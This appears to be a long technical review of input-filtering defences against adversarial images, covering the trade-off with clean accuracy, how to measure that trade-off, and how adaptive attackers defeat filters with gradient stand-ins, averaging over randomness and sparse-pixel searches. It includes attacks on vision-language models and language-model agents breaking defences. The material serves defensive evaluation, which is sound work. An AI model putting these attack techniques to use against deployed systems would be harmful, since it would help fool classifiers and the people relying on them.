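There is even less evidence on medical images. Ahmed and colleagues do not report accuracy on clean X-rays after filtering. Their classifier was right on 98% of X-rays after a median filter removed a scattered-pixel attack, close to its usual 99%, so the filter itself cannot have done much damage. But the test was small, and hairline cracks and specks of calcium are the kind of detail that a median filter removes.

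### When a filter pays

Let a be the share of incoming images that carry a successful attack, c the loss of clean accuracy and R the recovery rate. The filter corrects a·R of all images and spoils (1 − a)·c of them. The two are equal when

a = c / (c + R)

Giulivi and colleagues measured a 3.7-point loss and 77.1% recovery for scratches, so the filter breaks even when about 4.6% of images (3.7 / 80.8) carry a successful attack. At that rate, 10,000 images would include 458 successful attacks, and the filter would repair about 353 of them while spoiling about 353 clean images. If only one image in a thousand carries a successful attack, the filter spoils about 48 clean images for each attack it repairs.

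The calculation assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If an error caused by an attack does k times as much harm as an ordinary one, R becomes k·R, and the break-even share falls to about 0.5% for k = 10 and 0.05% for k = 100. A service that screens uploads for dangerous content might therefore have good reason to filter every image, while one that tags holiday photographs has little reason to do so.

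It also assumes that attackers do not adapt. If attackers learned to beat the filter and recovery fell to 20%, the break-even share would rise to 16%.

The choice of filter also depends on the attack rate. In the same tests, JPEG compression at quality 99 recovered only 25.7% of attacked pictures but lowered accuracy on clean ones by just 0.6 points, so it breaks even when 2.3% of pictures are attacked. Between that rate and about 5.7%, it does better than the median filter. Above that, the median filter does better because it recovers more of the attacked pictures.

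The task matters just as much. Under dense changes of up to 4 steps out of 255, SmoothShift raised accuracy on attacked pictures from 30.3% to 69.8% on VQAv2 and from 10.9% to 42.4% on TextVQA. Its gain across all attacked pictures offsets its loss on clean ones when attackers alter 1.7% of pictures on VQAv2 and 8.2% on TextVQA.

### Filtering fewer pixels

A filter that leaves most pixels alone should do less damage to clean images, and the selective median filter used against scaling attacks does preserve about 99% of predictions on them. *Dyslexify* (2025) tests a much stronger filter as a baseline defence against typographic attacks, in which someone adds a misleading word to a picture so that CLIP labels the word instead of the object. The baseline runs a text detector and applies a Gaussian blur with a 51-pixel kernel inside the detected boxes.

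Accuracy on clean pictures from 100 ImageNet classes changed by less than 0.3 points across five sizes of CLIP. Accuracy on pictures with added words rose by 19 to 33 points, for example from 46.9% to 68.5% on the smallest model. Applying the same blur to a whole picture would leave little to recognise.

These pictures show objects that a model can usually identify without reading. The method would be useless for a model that has to read a sign, and on an X-ray it could erase the "R" that marks the patient's right side. Limiting the loss of accuracy also depends on finding the right region. Hayes's saliency method, which often blanks out the main object, lowered Inception v3's accuracy by almost 23 points, far more than a median filter over the whole picture did.

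### Filtering only flagged images

A system can also filter only the images that a detector flags. If the detector flags 5% of clean images and filtering lowers accuracy on those by the usual 3.7 points, overall accuracy on clean images falls by less than 0.2 points. But the flagged images may not be typical. A feature-squeezing detector flags images whose predicted probabilities change most under filtering, and these include most of the clean images that the filter causes the model to mislabel, so filtering only the flagged images would prevent very little of the accuracy loss. The detector should use a different signal, or the system should send flagged images to a person instead of filtering them.

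*AVERT* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to vision-language models, but repairs the model's internal activations instead of the pixels. The model first answers as usual. The program then checks whether removing the most unusual components of those activations makes the answer much less likely, and whether the answer stays likely when an unrelated question replaces the user's. If either is true, the model answers again without those components.

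In development tests, the checks flagged 99.5% of successful attacks and 5.2% of clean answers. The success rate of attackers who did not know of the defence fell from 86–90% to at most 0.6%. The models kept at least 96% of their usual performance on average over thirteen benchmarks. If the checks flagged a similar share of answers on those benchmarks, a loss near 4% would mean that the repair spoiled most of the flagged answers, and that the loss stayed small because few answers were flagged.

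### Training on filtered images

Training the classifier on filtered images should remove the mismatch, leaving only the loss of accuracy from missing detail. There is little direct evidence of this for filters used as defences, but Hosseini and colleagues cite studies in which training on perturbed images made classifiers more robust to such perturbations.

*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* tested a related idea by further training its sharpening network on images blurred with its own filter. Clean accuracy rose from 92.5% to 94.3% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 75.3% to 74.9% on ImageNet. The network was originally trained on ImageNet, so it had more to gain from training on the less familiar CIFAR-10 images. However, the CIFAR-10 gain is only about as large as the reported variation of roughly ±1.5 points, and the ImageNet change is well within its variation of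 about one point.

Training a model only on altered pictures can make it less accurate on ordinary ones. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* includes a ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures, which keep an object's shape but replace its texture. It labelled 60.2% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 76.2% for the standard model and 74.6% for one trained on both kinds. A system that filters only flagged images gives its model both filtered and ordinary pictures, so it is better to train on a mixture. Training requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents its model usually can't do it.

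### Measuring the loss on one's own images

Testing a filter requires labelled images from the system's real traffic, run through its real decoding and resizing steps. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports accuracy separately for clean and attacked images, before and after processing. The same four measurements show how much accuracy a filter loses on clean images and how much it recovers on attacked ones.

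The defender should run each clean image with and without the filter and count the changes. If the filter turns b correct labels wrong and g wrong labels right among n images, the loss and its approximate 95% margin are

loss = (b − g) / n, margin ≈ 2 · √(b + g) / n

If filtering turns 60 correct predictions wrong and 23 wrong predictions correct among 1,000 clean images, accuracy falls by 3.7 percentage points, give or take 1.8. Without labels, the share of predictions that change still gives an upper limit on the loss of accuracy.

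The average loss can be small even when the filter badly affects one class, so the defender should repeat the count for each class. This requires many images per class. If filtering 50 images of a class makes four correct labels wrong and one wrong label correct, accuracy falls by 6 points with a margin of error of 9, so the drop could be due to chance. With 400 images and the same proportions, the margin shrinks to about 3 points. The classes that look worst in one sample may also be there by chance, so the defender should test them on a fresh sample before acting on the result.

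To check whether object size explains the loss, the defender can measure the shorter side of each object in pixels, at the point where the filter runs, and group the images into bands such as under 16, 16 to 32, 32 to 64 and over 64. Thickness is a better measure for thin things such as cables or cracks, and letter height is better for text. If nearly all the loss falls in the smallest band, a smaller window or a higher input resolution may fix it. If large objects lose as much as small ones, the mismatch with training is the more likely cause.

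## Testing the filter against an attacker who knows it

A recovery rate measured on ready-made attack images applies only to attackers who ignore the filter. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, call these attackers static, as opposed to adaptive. Most of the high recovery rates for median filters come from static tests. For example, *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that two networks correctly labelled 79.8% and 85.3% of CIFAR-10 pictures that had been median-filtered after a scattered-pixel attack. *FAdeML* (2018) points out that most earlier attacks had ignored noise filters in front of the model.

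### Filter and model as one system

An adaptive attacker treats the filter as one more layer of the model. If g is the filter and f the model, the whole system computes f(g(x)), and the attacker looks for a picture x′ close to x for which f(g(x′)) is a wrong label. A ready-made attack picture only has to fool f alone, but an attacker who tests every candidate after filtering keeps only those that the model still mislabels.

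Most attacks use the gradient, which measures how a small change in each input number affects the model's error. With a filter in place, the attacker has to calculate the gradient through the filter too. This is possible with a median filter because its output equals one of the nine values in the window. Raising that value slightly raises the output by the same amount, while small changes to the other eight have no effect. If the filter rounds the colours instead, a small change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attack no direction to follow.

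*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes how testers can mistake a failed attack for robustness. The attack fails because its gradient is useless, but pictures that fool the system still exist. The gradient can be useless because of rounding, randomness that changes it from one run to the next, or very long chains of computation that shrink it to nothing or make it extremely large.

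Their answer to operations like rounding is to run the real filter forwards but use a simpler stand-in when computing the gradient. A filtered picture looks much like the original, so the simplest stand-in is no filter at all:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂)

The attacker filters the current picture, works out which change to the filtered picture would raise the model's error, applies that change to the unfiltered picture, and repeats. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. The forward calculation has to use the real filter. When Athalye and colleagues used a stand-in for the filter in both the forward and backward calculations, the attack either failed or became many times less effective. A poor stand-in can also make a defence look strong, as it did in the first test of local gradients smoothing.

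If the filter is random, the attacker averages the gradient over several random versions t of it:

∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ]

One defence in the same study resized and padded each picture at random. Its designers had dismissed an attack on the full range of random choices as "computationally impossible". An attack that averaged over those choices lowered the model's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

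### A median filter inside the attack

He and colleagues built median filters into two classifiers and attacked each combination as a whole. They drew 100 test pictures each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and kept those that the classifier labelled correctly. Their attack, based on one of Carlini and Wagner's, minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · J( f(g(x′)), y )

The first term is the size of the change. J is a penalty that falls as the filtered picture moves towards a wrong label, y is the correct label, and c sets the balance between the two terms.

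On MNIST, the attack succeeded on every picture with all nine windows tested. The table gives the average size of the change for some of these windows. The last column converts it to a typical change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Median window | Success | Average L2 distance | Steps per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 1.38 | 12.6 |
| 2×2 | 100% | 1.57 | 14.3 |
| 3×3 | 100% | 1.29 | 11.7 |
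| 1×5 | 100% | 0.93 | 8.5 |
| 5×5 | 100% | 0.61 | 5.6 |

The attacker needed larger changes only against windows with an even side (1×2, 2×1 and 2×2), and those changes were at most 14% larger. With the 5×5 window, the attacker needed less than half the change that worked without a filter, probably because a 5×5 median erases thin pen strokes and leaves the classifier less sure of the digit before the attack begins. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded every time against a 2×2 median, with an average distance of 0.205, compared with 0.214 without the filter. Both distances are about one brightness step per value.

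Rounding the colours did better. Reducing MNIST to black and white raised the average distance to 3.86, and reducing CIFAR-10 to eight levels per colour raised it to 0.945. But He and colleagues tested rounding by running the ordinary attack from many random starting points and checking whether any picture along the way still fooled the classifier after rounding. They did not compute a gradient through this defence, so some of the extra distance may reflect a weaker attack.

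The experiment used small networks and images, but the result is hard to dismiss because one successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness. However, the attack minimises the total change and spreads it over many pixels, so the experiment provides little evidence about attacks on scattered pixels, which a median filter should handle best.

### The defence that stopped 60% of attacks

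In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2018) tried five ways of processing ImageNet pictures before classification: random cropping and rescaling, rounding to eight levels per colour, JPEG compression, total variation minimisation and quilting. Their version of total variation minimisation discards half the pixels at random and reconstructs the simplest picture that fits the rest. Quilting rebuilds the picture from 5×5 pieces taken from a store of a million cut from clean pictures.

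They deliberately left out the median filter, writing that it is "likely" a weak remedy because an attacker can compute gradients through it. They expected a strong defence to be both random and hard to differentiate, like total variation minimisation and quilting.

According to the abstract, the best defence eliminates 60% of strong gray-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box attacks. The gray-box attacker in these tests knows the model's design and weights but doesn't know that the picture is processed before it reaches the model. An ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 76% of clean pictures correctly. On attacked pictures, it labelled 40% to 60% correctly with averaging over random crops, and 30% to 40% with total variation minimisation or quilting.

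Training the networks on processed pictures helped a great deal when the attacker designed the attack on an ordinary network, and quilting then stopped 80% to 90% of attacks. When the attacker had the retrained network but still not the processing step, accuracy with cropping, total variation minimisation or quilting was between 31% and 50%. Much of the protection had therefore depended on the attacker not having the retrained network's weights.

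Athalye and colleagues then attacked all five with full knowledge of the defence. They averaged over the random crops, used the identity function as a stand-in for rounding and JPEG compression, and combined the two techniques for total variation minimisation and quilting. The attack produced the label they had chosen every time, and accuracy under the strongest defence fell to 0%. They used the smallest change that Guo and colleagues had considered, 1% of the picture's magnitude, or very roughly one brightness step per value.

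The two papers' numbers are consistent because they were measured against different attackers. The 60% depended on keeping the processing step secret. That is hard to do when only a handful of filters are in common use, and He and colleagues found that pictures made to beat one defence often beat others.

### Changes that survive Gaussian and median filters

Thang and Matsui (2020), in *Search Space of Adversarial Perturbations against Image Filters*, asked what kind of change gets through a filter. They used an iterative attack to make Inception v3 label photographs of a vending machine, a keyboard and a computer mouse as a street sign. They made three versions of each photograph, measuring the change by its L1 norm (the sum of all changes) in one, its L2 norm in another and its L-infinity norm in the third. Without a filter, the model gave "street sign" a probability of at least 99.9% in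 every case. The table shows the probability of the original label after filtering, in per cent, as a range over the three photographs.

| Picture | Gaussian 3×3 | Median 3×3 | Gaussian 5×5 | Median 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 56–93 | 76–94 | 52–96 | 40–92 |
| L1 attack | 52–59 | 67–91 | 56–91 | 45–88 |
| L2 attack | 12–60 | 17–57 | 41–76 | 38–80 |
| L-infinity attack | 0–3 | 0–14 | 1–13 | 6–27 |

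The L-infinity attack defeated all four filters, but its changes were also the easiest to see. The test doesn't separate the effect of the norm from that of the size of the change, and the larger change alone may explain the result. After the 5×5 median, the attacker's label had a probability of 0.1% or less on two of the L-infinity pictures and zero on the third, but the filter did not restore the original label. Counting only the attacker's label would have hidden this failure.

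Thang and Matsui tested only three photographs, which is too few to rank filters, and did not include the filter in the attack. Their results are still useful when compared with those of He and colleagues. In Thang and Matsui's tests, the 5×5 median generally removed more of the attack than the 3×3, but He and colleagues found that the 5×5 was the easiest of all to beat when the attacker allowed for it. A defender who chose a window size from static tests alone could therefore choose the worse one.

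### Stronger attacks with scattered pixels

The standard test for scattered pixels is sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of three attacks that *Sparse-PGD* (2024) introduced. The attacks run in turn for up to 10,000 steps each, and each is tried only on images for which the earlier ones failed. Two are versions of sPGD, which uses the gradient to choose both the pixels and their colours and accepts every step. The third, Sparse-RS, swaps pixels at random without using the gradient, gives the new ones random extreme colours, and keeps a swap only if it brings the model closer to a mistake.

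*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* combines the two approaches in an attack called GRS. GRS uses the gradient to propose which pixels to swap and which extreme colours to give them, but keeps a swap only if it makes the model's actual output worse. The table shows the percentage of all test pictures that the model still labelled correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The sPGD column gives the better of its two versions.

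| Model | Pixels changed | sPGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 5 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on dense changes | 20 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on scattered pixels | 20 | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| ImageNet, standard | 20 | 23.9 | 20.0 | 17.6 | 17.2 |
| ImageNet, standard | 50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, standard | 100 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
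| ImageNet transformer, trained on dense changes | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

In 17 of 18 main settings, GRS was stronger than the ensemble or within one point of it, and in eight it was significantly stronger. On CIFAR-10, it ran 3.7 to 5.0 times faster than the ensemble's members did when run in full.

The third row shows that testing with gradients alone can overstate a model's robustness. That model kept 75% accuracy under sPGD, but a random search cut it to 35%. Three other attacks, σ-zero, PGD₀ and GreedyPixel, were weaker still in most of the tests. In five-pixel attacks on the standard CIFAR-10 model, GreedyPixel left 61.1% of pictures correctly labelled, ten times as many as GRS.

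None of the models had a filter in front of it, and the attacks would probably need changes to test one fairly. On a flat area, a 3×3 median erases any single altered pixel, so swapping one pixel at a time often leaves the model's output unchanged and gives the search no improvement to accept. A fair test would also let the attack move clusters of five or six pixels together and favour places near edges, where fewer altered pixels can change the median.

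### What a filter can still do

A filter can raise the number of pixels an attacker needs to change. On a flat area, if an attacker alters five pixels in one 3×3 window, a median filter leaves one or two altered pixels, so an attacker who changes 20 pixels ends up with about four small altered spots. An unfiltered standard CIFAR-10 model classifies about 21% of pictures correctly when an attacker changes three pixels and about 6% when the attacker changes five. If the filter had no other effect, the filtered model's accuracy under a 20-pixel attack would therefore be between those two figures, compared with almost zero without the filter.

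By this rough estimate, the filter forces the attacker to change about five times as many pixels, though edges would help the attacker. On a 224-by-224 picture, an attacker who needed 50 pixels would then need 250, or about 0.5% of the picture. The increase is useful if a person looks at the picture, because clusters are easier to notice than single dots, or if something outside the attacker's control limits the number of pixels. An attacker who uploads files usually has no such limit.

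Selective filters against scaling attacks have a stronger claim to withstand an attacker who knows the filter, because an attacker who wants to hide a whole picture has to make the tampering visible.

A filter can stop attackers who do not adapt, such as those who reuse old images or cannot find out what the system does, but this isn't guaranteed. In the competition entry described by Kurakin and colleagues, a 2×2 median filter made almost no difference to the error rates of models without adversarial training.

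Attackers who cannot adapt to a defence are also becoming rarer. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) wrote in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and need careful tuning to each defence. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) had agents built on language models attempt that work. One agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of real research defences, and a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Language models have improved greatly since those March 2025 results, so a defender shouldn't count on attackers lacking the skill.

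*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) reports the fullest recent test of a filter. Its defence adds random noise to every image and then applies a bilateral filter repeatedly, in both training and use. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel value changed by up to 8 levels, the best settings raised a small network's accuracy under a ten-step attack from 0.2% to 47.3%. Under a 50-step attack that averaged over the noise, accuracy was 30.8%.

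Even 30.8% may be too high. The averaging attack used only two random samples per step, whereas Athalye and colleagues found ten useful against another random defence. The ten-step attack was evidently too weak as well, because a one-step attack did more damage (43.9%). The one-step attack also did more damage to an adversarially trained network with neither filter nor noise, so the problem seems to lie partly in the ten-step attack.

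The gain also shrank in larger networks with adversarial training. In one of them, noise and filtering raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 61.6% to 68.6%, but only to 63.7% when the attack averaged over the noise. With more filter passes, accuracy was 69.6% without averaging and 67.2% with it. Stalder and colleagues suspect that some of the bilateral filter's apparent benefit comes from obscured gradients. They also designed an attack on their own defence that computes gradients on filtered pictures without the noise, and the defence still improved accuracy. On Imagenet10, however, this attack did less damage than the averaging attack to every version of the network, including the undefended one, so the improvement is weak evidence for the defence. The combination of noise and filtering probably gives a real but modest benefit, most of it from the noise.

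An attacker can adapt to a filter with a very simple change. In *Checkerboard*, making the backdoor pattern coarser raised the attack's success rate against a 5×5 mean filter from about 1% to 72.6%.

### A test in order

1. Write down what the attacker can do before running anything: which pixels, how many, by how much, with what knowledge and how many queries, and whether any wrong label counts. Athalye and colleagues advise assuming at least that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training method and can query it. The claim should be one that a test can refute, such as "60% accuracy when an attacker who knows the filter changes up to 20 pixels".

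2. Assemble the complete system, with its real decoding, resizing, filter and border handling. Save each attack picture as an ordinary image file and load it again, since a file can't hold fractions of a brightness step. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that earlier tests often fed pictures straight into the model, and that models looked less vulnerable once the normal preprocessing was back in place.

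3. Attack the model without the filter. This gives the baseline, and it shows whether the attack works at all. Then run the same pictures through the filter to get the static result, and label it as such.

4. Attack filter and model together with gradients. For a median, try the exact gradient, the identity and a local average as stand-ins, because the exact gradient changes abruptly whenever another pixel becomes the middle one. Average over any randomness, and increase the number of samples and steps until the result stops changing. Athalye and colleagues consider a limit below several thousand steps artificial.

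5. Add attacks that use no gradient, such as Sparse-RS for scattered pixels, and let them move clusters. Count a picture as broken if any attack breaks it. On the standard ImageNet model with 50 pixels, the better sPGD run left 3.7% and Sparse-RS 5.3%, but only 2.6% survived the whole ensemble.

6. Repeat everything over a range of budgets, for example 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 pixels, and continue until accuracy reaches zero. Plot the results with and without the filter. The horizontal distance between the two curves is the number of extra pixels that the filter forces the attacker to change.

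7. Report clean accuracy beside every figure, from the same model and the same settings. With 1,000 pictures the margin of error is about three percentage points. With 100 pictures, even a result of no survivors is compatible with a true accuracy of 3%.

Some results point to a faulty attack rather than a good filter. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
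- An attack without gradients does better than one with them.
- Unlimited changes do not bring accuracy to zero.
- Random guessing finds successful changes that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences obscure gradients without showing any of these five signs, so the absence of all five does not prove that the gradients are sound.

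A defence can still fail after its designers have tested it with an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose designers had all tried one. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced the apparent strength of a defence called Sabre to a bug in its test code. Correcting one line reduced its accuracy under attack to 0%. The designers revised the defence three times, and each time Carlini defeated the new version with another one-line change. It therefore helps to have someone other than the filter's designer run the attacks, and to repeat them whenever the filter, its window or the resizing step changes.
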